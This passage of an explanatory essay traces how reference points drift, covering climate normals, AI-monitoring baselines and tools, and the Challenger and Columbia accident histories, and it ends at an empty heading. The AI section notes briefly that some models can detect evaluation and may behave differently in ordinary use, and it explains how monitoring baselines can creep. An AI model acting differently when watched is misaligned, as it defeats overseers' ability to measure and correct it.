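# Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines: how reference points drift, and whether the same happens in AI monitoring

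## What is a reference point, and how can it drift?

A reference point, or baseline, is the standard or recorded state against which people compare a new observation. A nurse compares a patient's temperature with 37 °C, and a shopkeeper compares this December's sales with last December's. The comparison works only while the reference point stays where people think it is. If it moves a little each time someone accepts a small departure, people can miss a large change because no single step looks large. Scholars in the sociology of organizations and in fisheries science have each described a way this can happen. Whether it also happens in organizations that monitor AI systems is a newer question and harder to settle.

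When a weather presenter calls a July afternoon three degrees warmer than normal, the "normal" is a thirty-year average. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines the standard version as the average over the most recent thirty years finishing in a year that ends in 0, currently 1991 to 2020. Suppose a town opens its cooling centers whenever the forecast is more than five degrees above that normal. The thirty-year average is the reference point, and the five degrees are the tolerance, the size of departure that people accept without acting. Every ten years, the averaging period moves forward by a decade. This deliberate replacement of an old reference point with a new one is called re-baselining.

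If the town's July normal rises from 27 to 28 °C at the changeover, the centers will open above 33 °C instead of 32 °C. Residents will have to sit through hotter afternoons before the centers open, even though the council never voted for that and the wording of the five-degree rule has not changed.

There was still a good reason to move the normal. Before 2015 the standard periods did not overlap, so 1961–1990 would have remained in use until the end of 2020, when its midpoint would have been 45 years in the past. In a changing climate, as WMO (2021) explained, a normal that old is "unlikely to provide good guidance for most climate applications". A farmer deciding what to plant, for example, wants to know what this decade is like. But the same reform kept 1961–1990 as a fixed reference period for assessing long-term climate change. According to WMO, normals are mainly used as a benchmark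 for judging current conditions and as an indication of the conditions a place is likely to have. A single normal can serve both purposes in a stable climate but not in a warming one, so meteorologists now keep two.

### A monitored AI system

AI monitoring has the same parts. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" for any type of measurement, continuous or not, and count a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. An AI monitor is therefore whatever takes the measurements, such as a script that counts mistakes or a second model that reads the first one's output. Systems tested before release still need monitoring, because developers mostly run those tests in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs on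 different occasions, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues describe both best practice and vocabulary in the field as nascent. They list detecting drift among the open challenges.

Suppose a company uses a model to pick out complaints from customer emails. Before release, staff test the model on emails already sorted by hand, and it gets 4 percent of them wrong. This error rate is the baseline. The staff decide to accept a rise of 2 percentage points, so the monitor raises an alert when the error rate in live use goes above 6 percent.

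Commercial tools do much of this work. *Create a model quality baseline*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a service that is now closed to new customers but still available to existing ones. The user supplies a dataset containing the model's predictions and the true answers. The software calculates how well the model did and suggests "constraints", thresholds beyond which it will report a violation. Producing the baseline and the thresholds in the same run is convenient, but it begins to blur the difference between how well the model performed and what counts as a violation.

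### The usual and the acceptable

One reference point is a record of what is usual, for example that this model gets about 4 percent of this sort of email wrong. The other is a standard of what is acceptable, which here means how many complaints the company can tolerate missing. That standard depends on what happens to a customer whose complaint goes unread, so no amount of data about the model can settle it.

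Engineers routinely make this distinction in factory quality control. JMP's *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), a page from the manual of a statistics program, describes control limits as numbers that the software calculates from the process's own data, which engineers use to see when the process has changed. Specification limits come from the customer or the design. If a machine has made rods 0.2 millimeters too thick for a year, it may stay within its control limits even though every rod fails the specification and has to be scrapped.

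Guidance on AI monitoring tends to distinguish less carefully between what is normal and what is acceptable. AWS advises customers to generate statistics and constraints from baseline data that "define normal behavior", and in the next sentence to set alerts for performance outside "acceptable limits". A reader could easily take these for one idea. AWS rightly recommends that users review the suggested thresholds and change them where necessary, but its example is a threshold so strict that it produces more alerts than the user wants. That example concerns noise and doesn't address how much error is acceptable. Rao and colleagues also combine the two ideas when they sum up one of their six categories of monitoring by asking whether a system continues to work as intended. "Continues" calls for a comparison with the past, and "as intended" calls for a comparison with a standard.

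Both the record of what is usual and the standard for what is acceptable can change for good reasons. Records have to be kept up to date, and a standard may need revision when experience shows it to be needlessly strict or dangerously lax. Drift becomes dangerous when people start using the record as the standard without noticing, which happens most easily when nobody has written the standard down separately. The town with the cooling centers set its threshold at "five degrees above normal" instead of at a fixed temperature, so the threshold moved when the normal did.

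### Comparing with the last version or with a fixed one

People can judge each version in a series only against the one just before it (stepwise comparison) or against one fixed earlier state or standard (anchored comparison). For example, parents who see their child every day miss growth that is obvious when they compare the child's height with old pencil marks on a door frame.

Arize's *Set up Drift Monitors*, a guide to another commercial monitoring tool, recommends a moving window of recent live data as the baseline for catching sudden drift, and the model's training data for catching gradual drift. (The tool can track changes in a model's inputs and predictions as well as its errors, which helps when the true answers arrive late.) The default is the moving window, which covers two weeks of live data, delayed by three days, and the ready-made monitors compare it with the most recent 72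 hours. A system that changed slightly each week could pass that comparison all year. An anchored baseline, such as the training data, goes out of date, which Arize gives as one reason to prefer a moving one. An alert may then mean only that the world has changed since the baseline was set.

Stepwise comparison makes baseline creep possible, though not certain. Baseline creep is the cumulative movement of a reference point through a series of small, separately accepted changes. Medical laboratories know this problem well because they regularly have to check a new batch, or lot, of a chemical reagent against the previous one. In *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, Ambade, Misra and colleagues (2021) examined 60 such changeovers during one year in a laboratory in Pune, India. Under the general rule they describe, a laboratory accepts a new lot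 if control samples fall within the range set for the old lot and patients' results differ by less than 10 percent. Patients' results could therefore rise by 9 percent at every changeover and still meet the second condition.

In Pune, a regression analysis found no cumulative shift in three tests, one for calcium and two for liver enzymes, that had each gone through five lots in the year. Small errors in opposite directions can cancel. But five changeovers, each checked on ten patients' samples, are a fairly weak test for slow drift, and Ambade and colleagues warn that other laboratories may differ. They cite a report of long-term drift that had gone undetected at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. So creep is possible under stepwise comparison, and how often it happens has to be checked case by case.

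### Four ways to move a reference point

A reference point can move by formal decision, by automatic rule, by habit or by forgetting. The 2015 change to the climate normals was a formal decision endorsed by a congress, and anyone who wonders why the normal is warmer than it used to be can look up when and why it changed.

An automatic rule can keep changing a baseline after a single decision to switch it on, or perhaps without any decision if it is the default. Arize offers a setting named "Automatic Baseline Update", which makes the most recently uploaded training or validation dataset the new baseline, regardless of its version or date range. The company recommends it for models that users retrain often. If users choose the dataset by hand instead, the baseline stays the same until someone changes it. The tool can also recalculate the alert threshold as new data arrive, so both the baseline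 and the threshold may change without anyone reviewing them.

A reference point can drift through habit, when people see a departure from it, nothing bad follows, and after enough repetitions they stop regarding it as a departure. The University of Chicago Press describes a cultural drift of this kind, in which people slowly reclassify as "okay" what they had once classified as "not okay". A reference point can also drift through forgetting, without anyone accepting a departure. The person who remembered the old figure leaves, or the file goes missing, and the successors start from what they find.

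Well-known theories describe how habit and forgetting each shift a reference point. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance for the process by which an organization repeatedly redefines signals of danger as acceptable and normal. The idea comes from Vaughan's 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes the process to production pressures, poor communication and workplace culture.

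Each generation judges change against the conditions it first encountered, so it doesn't count the losses that happened before its time. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this shifting baseline syndrome.

### Why a model update raises the question

A model update is any change that puts a different version of a model into use. Engineers may retrain the existing model on newer data or replace it with a successor. This is ordinary maintenance, because performance can degrade over time. AWS's *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation* recommends identifying the right time and frequency for retraining.

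After an update, though, the recorded baseline describes a model that is no longer running. Suppose the new version of the complaint sorter gets 5 percent of emails wrong, up from 4, because it now handles two more languages. If the staff keep the old baseline, they are comparing the new model with one that had an easier job, and a rise of one more point will trigger the alert. If they record 5 percent as the new baseline and keep the 2-point tolerance, the alert moves from 6 percent to 7. The staff did need to measure the usual error rate again. But a 7 percent error rate is just as bad for the customers whose complaints go missing as it would have been before the update, and the staff could have recorded the new figure and left the alert at 6 percent.

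An organization that updates its models several times a year faces this choice each time, and a series of baseline resets can look much like what Vaughan and Pauly described. That similarity doesn't show that either account explains the resets, because anything that moves in small, accepted steps will resemble both. An explanation has to identify what is moving the reference point and imply a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong.

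In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that the conditions Vaughan found at NASA are present at the leading AI developers, and that each generation of systems released without catastrophe expands the implicit safety baseline for the next. They concede that "consistency is not proof". For instance, a company's revision of its safety policy may be a sign of normalization, or the company may simply have learned something. They suggest that a long series of revisions can partly distinguish the two, because learning should follow new safety information while normalization should follow moves by competitors. The same test could apply to monitoring baselines if organizations record what prompted each reset.

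## How did damaged O-rings become acceptable before Challenger?

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. All seven people aboard died. Engineers had known for more than four years that gas could damage the rubber O-rings that sealed those joints. They inspected the O-rings after each flight and, from 1984, usually wrote down why they thought it safe to fly again, so readers can trace almost flight by flight how the reference point moved and why. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident set out the record in chapter VI of its 1986 report.

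### A joint with two seals

Each booster's fuel sat in four stacked steel cases. Where two cases met, a rim on one (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped channel on the other (the clevis), and two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inch thick, ran around the joint. Putty filled the space between the cases to keep burning gas off the rubber. Morton Thiokol, which designed and built the boosters, expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty toward the first, or primary, ring. The air trapped between them would then squeeze the ring into the gap between tang and clevis and seal it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it would seal the gap in the same way.

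Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. The tolerance for gas damage was therefore zero.

In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its analysis had predicted that the pressure would close the joint. Instead the tang and clevis bent apart, by as much as 0.052 inch, and squeezed the O-rings less just when the rings needed to seal. Engineers called this joint rotation. Thiokol didn't think it would cause significant problems and planned no further tests to check.

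Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, were much more worried. In October 1977 Leon Ray recommended redesigning the tang and described "no change" as unacceptable. Ray then drafted two memos, which branch chief John Miller signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In the second, they warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. The Commission found no reply. In February 1979 Ray visited two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one said the gap was larger than any they had dealt with and suggested considering a different type of seal.

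NASA and Thiokol adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims (thin metal strips that tighten the fit), and in 1980 NASA told a review committee that the safety factors were adequate. Diane Vaughan points out in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that Ray, an engineer, had listed ways to make the design acceptable and later joined the team that carried them out, so his concerns were not entirely ignored. But he and Miller had called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in 1979, and the joint's basic design did not change.

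### From two seals to one

NASA ranked parts by the consequences of failure. In November 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, for parts whose total failure could destroy the vehicle but which had a backup (the R stands for redundancy). Engineers wrote in the same entry that they did not know whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, told the Commission that wording like that described category 1, where a part has no backup.

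A year later, the second shuttle flight, STS-2, returned with 0.053 inch of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint, one of the joints between cases. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a field joint's primary ring in a recovered booster. Before each flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, which started with the contractor and went up through Marshall (Level III) and the program office in Houston (Level II) to headquarters in Washington (Level I). Nobody at any level considered the STS-2 erosion in the review for the next flight, and Marshall's problem-tracking system had no entry for it in 1982. So when erosion first appeared, nobody in the formal review decided how much would be too much.

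More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and on December 17 they moved the joint to category 1. The joint now broke a program rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure, so NASA needed a signed exception, called a waiver. L. Michael Weeks at headquarters approved one on March 28, 1983, days before the launch of STS-6. Two officials told the Commission that the waiver's purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

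Engineers justified flying with one dependable seal by citing tests of the shuttle joint and the good record of the Titan III rocket, which had a single O-ring in each joint. The comparison with Titan was weaker than it sounded, because Titan's designers did not intend the O-ring to take the brunt of the pressure. Titan's insulation fitted tightly across the joint, while the shuttle had only putty to shield the O-rings.

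NASA had lowered the written standard from two seals to one, but the managers involved still believed the second seal would work as a backup. Glynn Lunney, who ran the program office when it handled the waiver, testified that he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time", except when the dimensions of a joint's parts combined badly. Neither the new entry nor the waiver included that qualification. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R (redundant) long afterwards, and managers kept citing the backup as a reason to accept damage to the primary ring.

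### A limit in thousandths of an inch

In February 1984, flight 41-B (NASA had by then replaced simple flight numbers with codes) returned with O-ring erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint, where the case meets the nozzle. Marshall's problem report on the field joint described char 0.03 to 0.05 inch deep, but a Marshall engineer cited 0.065 inch in a memo that month.

Thiokol believed that holes in the putty focused the hot gas into a jet, and calculated that the jet could erode at most 0.090 inch of an O-ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had held at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall staff therefore recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". On March 30 headquarters approved the next flight, 41-C, and accepted that some erosion might occur.

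The gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inch is about 5 percent. When a Commission member asked Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, to quantify the margin, he gave a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the 0.053 inch of erosion on STS-2 with another test, in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. A second questioner pointed out that the readiness reviews had relied on the 5 percent. Both calculations assume that the ring is already eroding, and neither covers a primary ring that doesn't seal at all, because the 0.090 maximum applied only if the ring sealed.

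Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints in April 1984, and Thiokol gave its final response in August 1985. NASA had launched nine more flights by then, counting 41-C.

### The leak check

After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so Thiokol and NASA raised the pressure. For field joints it went from 50 psi on the early flights to 200 psi from 41-B onward. But the air also blew holes in the putty, the kind that Thiokol blamed for the erosion. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, made this connection in April 1984.

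Before 41-B, inspectors had found damage in a field joint on only one flight. Afterwards, according to the Commission, it occurred on more than half of flights. The Commission's flight-by-flight list gives a lower figure, six of the fifteen flights before *Challenger*'s last, which is still a large increase. In the nozzle joints, problems rose from 12 percent of flights to 56 percent when the leak-check pressure went from 50 to 100 psi, and to 88 percent at 200 psi. NASA had also switched to a new putty in the summer of 1983, but Russell had considered the putty and did not think it was at fault. Mulloy agreed in testimony that the leak check could cause the holes.

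Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure anyway because they reasonably wanted to be sure that the rings could seal. As a result, they now expected some erosion as a side effect of a safety procedure, which made the next eroded ring easier to explain.

### A cold launch and a failed ring

Flight 51-C took off in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot had blown past the primary ring in two field joints, and one secondary ring showed the effects of heat for the first time. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly described the grease between the rings as black like coal. The blackened grease meant that gas had got past the primary ring before it sealed, and an unsealed ring can erode much faster.

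Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the problem more likely and that the next flight might show the same behavior, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable." Marshall's project office heard an 18-page analysis that included temperature as a concern. By the time the review reached headquarters on February 21, staff had cut the analysis to one page. They cited the review for 41-C, called the risk acceptable because exposure was brief and there was a backup, and left out temperature.

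Thiokol then ran bench tests in which engineers squeezed a ring and moved the metal away about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol estimated that the secondary ring had little chance of sealing later than about a third of a second after ignition.

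Worse damage turned up on June 25, when workers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, launched in April. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inch. Thiokol's latest model had put the maximum possible erosion at 0.070 inch, down from 0.090. In the headquarters review on July 2, presenters blamed the failure on a 100-psi leak check and proposed raising the pressure to 200 psi. They did not mention that the damage was more than twice the predicted maximum.

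In July, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which meant that each review had to address the problem until someone resolved it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He put no such constraint on the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why learning that the analysis had failed for one joint hadn't cast doubt on the same analysis for the other. Mulloy replied that the field joints already had the 200-psi check.

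In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure, but on January 23, 1986, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. *Challenger* flew five days later with no waiver on record.

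The table summarizes how the accepted condition changed. The damage is to field joints, except on 51-B.

| When | What engineers found | What NASA then accepted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | No damage expected | No gas on the rings; two working seals | Design requirement |
| STS-2, Nov. 1981 | 0.053 inch of erosion | Further flights, with no numerical limit | None in the readiness review |
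| Dec. 1982 to Mar. 1983 | Secondary ring might not seal once the joint rotated | One dependable seal | Titan's record; joint tests |
| 41-B, Feb. 1984 | Char 0.03 to 0.05 inch deep | Erosion up to a calculated 0.090 inch | A ring sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inch missing |
| 51-C, Jan. 1985 | Soot past primary rings; heat on a secondary | Some gas past the primary ring | Brief exposure; backup ring; the 41-C review |
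| 51-B, Apr. 1985 | Nozzle primary lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; secondary lost 0.032 | Further flights, with a waiver for each | Inadequate leak check, now raised to 200 psi |
| *Challenger*, Jan. 1986 | Forecast far colder than any earlier launch | Launch below 53°F | Temperature data inconclusive; erosion margin; backup ring |

The first case of erosion in the field joints was the deepest measured, but NASA grew willing to fly under a wider range of conditions. It accepted erosion, then gas getting past a ring, and then a launch in temperatures for which it had no flight experience.

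### The teleconference

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida could fall to 18°F overnight. At 8:45 that evening they held a teleconference with NASA staff at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center (Presidential Commission report, chapter V). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

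The engineers had taken that figure from 51-C, the coldest flight so far and the one with the worst escape of gas past a field-joint ring. Nobody had shown that rings worked above that temperature and failed below it. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on flight 61-A, at 75°F.

The flight records contained better evidence, but the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage, where no pattern was obvious. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had included the undamaged flights in the comparison. When the Commission did, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The second count could be four, because the boosters from STS-4 sank and could not be inspected.

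Mulloy rejected the engineers' reasoning and objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch but would not go against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off "his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

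Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol was used to proving that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the seal would fail, so uncertainty, which had previously counted against a launch, now counted in favor of one.

Thiokol's managers agreed that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. The first claim doesn't match the record. The largest cut a ring had survived in testing was 0.125 inch, about 2.4 times the erosion on STS-2 but less than the erosion on 51-B. The second claim relied on the secondary ring as a backup, which NASA had officially stopped counting on three years earlier.

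At Kennedy, Thiokol's Allan McDonald compared the launch with a fixed specification instead of with earlier flights. He understood that NASA had qualified the motor for 40 to 90°F, and asked how the agency could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool in a few hours however cold the air was.

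Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, considered the matter settled at Level III and did not tell Aldrich or headquarters. The Commission lists a joint temperature of 31°F for the launch the next morning.

### Vaughan's explanation

The Commission's findings suggested to many people, including Vaughan, that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She began studying the case as an example of misconduct, drawing on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that people had followed NASA's rules in each case.

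The waived launch constraint is her main example. At NASA, a waiver was a document that someone signed after an extra review, but Commission members had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". Engineers also wrote "acceptable risk" on the charts for every part of the shuttle, because NASA had decided before the first flight that some risk would always remain and that engineers should assess it before each launch. Still, the claim that nobody broke a rule goes too far. The Commission found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to Level II, as NASA's procedures required.

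Vaughan concluded that people had conformed to a standard they were themselves changing. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), she says this normalization happened in the official decisions before each flight. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, traces it through five steps: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. If the shuttle returns safely, the acceptance becomes a precedent for the next review.

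The events after 41-B follow this sequence closely. Inspectors found the char, Thiokol filed a problem report, engineers compared 0.090 inches with 0.095 inches, headquarters accepted the risk on March 30, and 41-C flew on April 6. When soot got past the rings on 51-C, staff cited the 41-C review. This was stepwise comparison, because they used the last review as their reference point instead of the design.

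STS-2 fits less well. The readiness review contains no decision to accept the O-ring damage, although Vaughan calls the first acceptance the critical decision and a manager told her that after it "You can't go back." Flights continued, and the official limit on damage came more than two years later.

#### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Vaughan argues that competent engineers kept accepting O-ring damage because they received the evidence one flight at a time, in three forms. One was the mixed signal, a sign of danger followed by signs that all was well. After the damage on STS-2, inspectors found no more in a field joint until 41-B, so it was easy to think that the problem had been small or that a fix had worked.

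A weak signal is ambiguous or seems unlikely to recur. The engineers linked the damage on 51-C to cold, but they thought they had just seen Florida's worst temperature change on record. Boisjoly said there was "no scramble to get temperature data". This helps explain why the bench tests didn't lead to a temperature limit, though the engineers had test evidence of the problem, having measured a ring failing to spring back at 50°F.

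A routine signal is one that occurs so often that people take it as a sign that the machine is working as predicted. By mid-1985 nearly every flight had erosion somewhere, mostly in the nozzle joints, and the engineers thought this happened because the leak check made holes in the putty. Frequent damage then seemed to confirm their explanation. The 51-B ring is harder to explain as a routine signal, because it failed in a way their model had ruled out. Mulloy called the failure new and significant but still let the next flight go ahead.

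#### The culture of production

The pattern of signals explains why engineers could trust the joint, but not why they kept flying instead of stopping to find out more. Vaughan attributes that to what she calls the culture of production, shared norms that make keeping to schedules, budgets and procedures seem the proper way to work. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that the program would largely pay for itself, and the agency declared the shuttle operational after its fourth flight. Managers and engineers both took the schedule for granted.

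NASA did stop flights for some problems. In *System Effects*, a 2005 book chapter, Vaughan gives the example of a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, a clear threat that halted launches until engineers fixed it permanently. NASA did not halt launches for a permanent fix to the O-rings, an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. One booster manager told Vaughan about spending far more time on the parachutes, because if they failed the booster would sink and cost money, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings."

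The culture also affected what counted as an argument. NASA had inherited a demand for rigorous numbers in launch decisions from the Apollo years. The engineers had numbers that supported flying, such as 0.090 and 0.095, but their case against it rested mostly on intuition. According to Vaughan, they couldn't interrupt the schedule to run tests as long as the existing data supported a launch, so they couldn't get the numbers they lacked. This part of the theory best explains the period from 41-B to the end of 1985, when NASA and Thiokol kept flying while the search for a cause dragged on.

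#### Structural secrecy

Several layers of review should have caught the problem. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, without anyone concealing it. Top officials depended on the project's own engineers for information. By Vaughan's account, day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to about two pages and ten minutes at the top, and the doubts dropped out along the way. The one-page chart after 51-C is one example. Another is that Marshall, as Aldrich discovered, had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for reporting anomalies to Level II.

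The Commission saw the same gaps and blamed Marshall's managers for a tendency to keep serious problems to themselves. Neither explanation easily fits what happened in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing on all the earlier erosion and said that flying was safe if the joints passed a 200-psi leak check and met some other conditions. Flights continued. Structural secrecy can account for this only in Vaughan's broader sense, in which officials knew about the damage but relied on the people below them to judge the risk.

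#### The same causes on the last night

Vaughan argues that all of these factors affected the teleconference. Thiokol's engineers rushed to finish their charts before fueling began, since canceling afterwards would be expensive, and nobody checked the charts as a set. As a result, the charts gave a 53°F limit but also included data suggesting that the rings would work at 30°F and had leaked at 75°F. Everyone judged the engineers' argument by NASA's usual standards, under which it was weak, even though a case for waiting arguably needed less proof than a case for launching. Vaughan also notes that NASA could have waited until the afternoon of launch day, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She takes the decision not to wait as a sign that the managers did not believe they were choosing something unsafe.

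People at the three sites could not see one another, or hear one another during Thiokol's private discussion. In that half hour, people in Alabama and Florida thought the launch was off, and Marshall's top decision maker began listing the people to call to stop it. The engineers in Utah never learned this. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone had anything to add. The engineers who still objected said nothing, and people at the other sites took their silence for agreement.

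## Why did foam loss follow a similar course before Columbia?

*Columbia* broke up during reentry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. Shuttle tanks had been losing foam since the first flight in 1981, although NASA's specification ruled it out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the problem through 113 missions. NASA mostly responded by changing what it called the problem, and it did much less testing to support each change than it had for the O-rings, where engineers had at least debated measurements in thousandths of an inch.

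### A tank that should have shed nothing

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, ice would have formed on it, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Machines sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of insulating foam. Workers shaped thicker pieces by hand over some fittings, including two ramps at the "bipod", the forward attachment between tank and orbiter.

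The specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, except material that the heat of ascent normally wore away. The orbiter's heat shield had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. Parts of it were soft enough to mark with a thumbnail.

After the first flight, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said that if they had known about the debris in advance, they would have had "a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight". But the orbiter had returned, and flights continued. In 1986 Aldrich cited foam strikes to the Challenger Commission as an example of how well the shuttle program managed risk.

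No mission met the debris requirement. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist, and the Board inferred it on the others from dents in the tiles. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across.

The left bipod ramp shed some of the largest pieces. Only 72 flights had pictures good enough to show whether it was intact, and it had lost foam on seven of them, or about one in ten. Nobody noticed two of those losses, in 1992 and 1994, until the Board had NASA review its pictures. Five of the seven were on *Columbia*, which investigators found had also been photographed more often. Since before the Challenger accident, it had carried a camera that photographed the tank, so NASA had bipod pictures from 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of *Discovery*'s 30. NASA's record of how often the ramp lost foam therefore depended partly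 on where it had put its cameras.

### From anomaly to maintenance

When NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly, a named group had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew. The table shows how NASA handled some of the main foam losses.

| Flight | What came off | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp | Closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles |
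| STS-32R, Jan. 1990 | Five patches of foam, the largest reaching into the ramp | Blamed trapped gas, made vent holes and closed the anomaly |
| STS-42, Jan. 1992 | Two patches 8 to 12 inches wide | Launched the next flight with the anomaly still open |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece of the ramp | One office called it an "accepted flight risk"; another said it was not a safety issue |
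| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam from other parts of the tank | Closed the anomalies as "in-family" |
| STS-87, Nov. 1997 | Many small pieces, which left 109 dents over an inch wide | Called the damage "out-of-family" and worked on the foam for nine flights |
| STS-112, Oct. 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | Declared no anomaly; assigned an "action" instead |

The paperwork for the first closure described repairs to the orbiter but no correction to the tank that had shed the foam. By the early 1990s, staff were calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning part of the work of getting an orbiter ready to fly again. They had some reason to, because NASA had always expected to replace tiles after a flight and had budgeted time and money for it, so foam damage looked like more of the same work.

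When inspectors compared the damage from STS-87 with statistics from 71 similar flights, they saw at once that it was unusual. To cut its use of ozone-depleting gases, NASA had changed the agent that made some of the foam expand, and the new foam began coming off earlier in the launch, in popcorn-sized bits. NASA thinned and vented the foam over the next nine missions, then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was simply the level NASA had experienced before. The specification still called for no debris, but in practice NASA's target had become the usual amount.

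### What "in-family" allowed

The November 2000 edition of NASA's problem-reporting rules defined an "in-family" problem as one that staff had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood". Performance outside the limits could also count as in-family if it had happened before and the shuttle program or the design project specifically approved it. A problem was "out-of-family" if it was outside the expected range or had not been experienced before.

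Suppose the limit is zero dents and an orbiter returns with a dent two inches wide. The first time, the dent is out-of-family. Once engineers have studied it and managers have approved their explanation, the next two-inch dent can be in-family, even though the limit is still zero. Managers now use a second reference point, past experience, to decide how urgently to respond. This is re-baselining by formal decision, and each approval can widen the range of experience a little further, which the Board described by comparing NASA's experience base to "an elastic waistband".

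NASA had introduced the category after Challenger to make sure that new and serious problems got more attention, which inevitably left less for the problems it moved into the other category.

As a safeguard, the definition required someone to understand the problem first. NASA didn't understand foam loss. It was still studying the causes when *Columbia* flew, and later tests suggested that the mechanisms it had mainly blamed could not occur under the conditions of fueling and launch. Yet in 1993 staff had closed two anomalies on the grounds that the debris was within the experience base, as if having seen foam loss before meant they knew why it happened.

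NASA used two other labels almost interchangeably, although they meant different things. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that a known and understood condition posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. An "accepted risk" was a real threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur. After STS-50, two offices gave the same foam loss different labels. Neither label fitted well, and foam loss on one flight in ten was too frequent to meet the definition of an accepted risk.

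### Two launches before an answer

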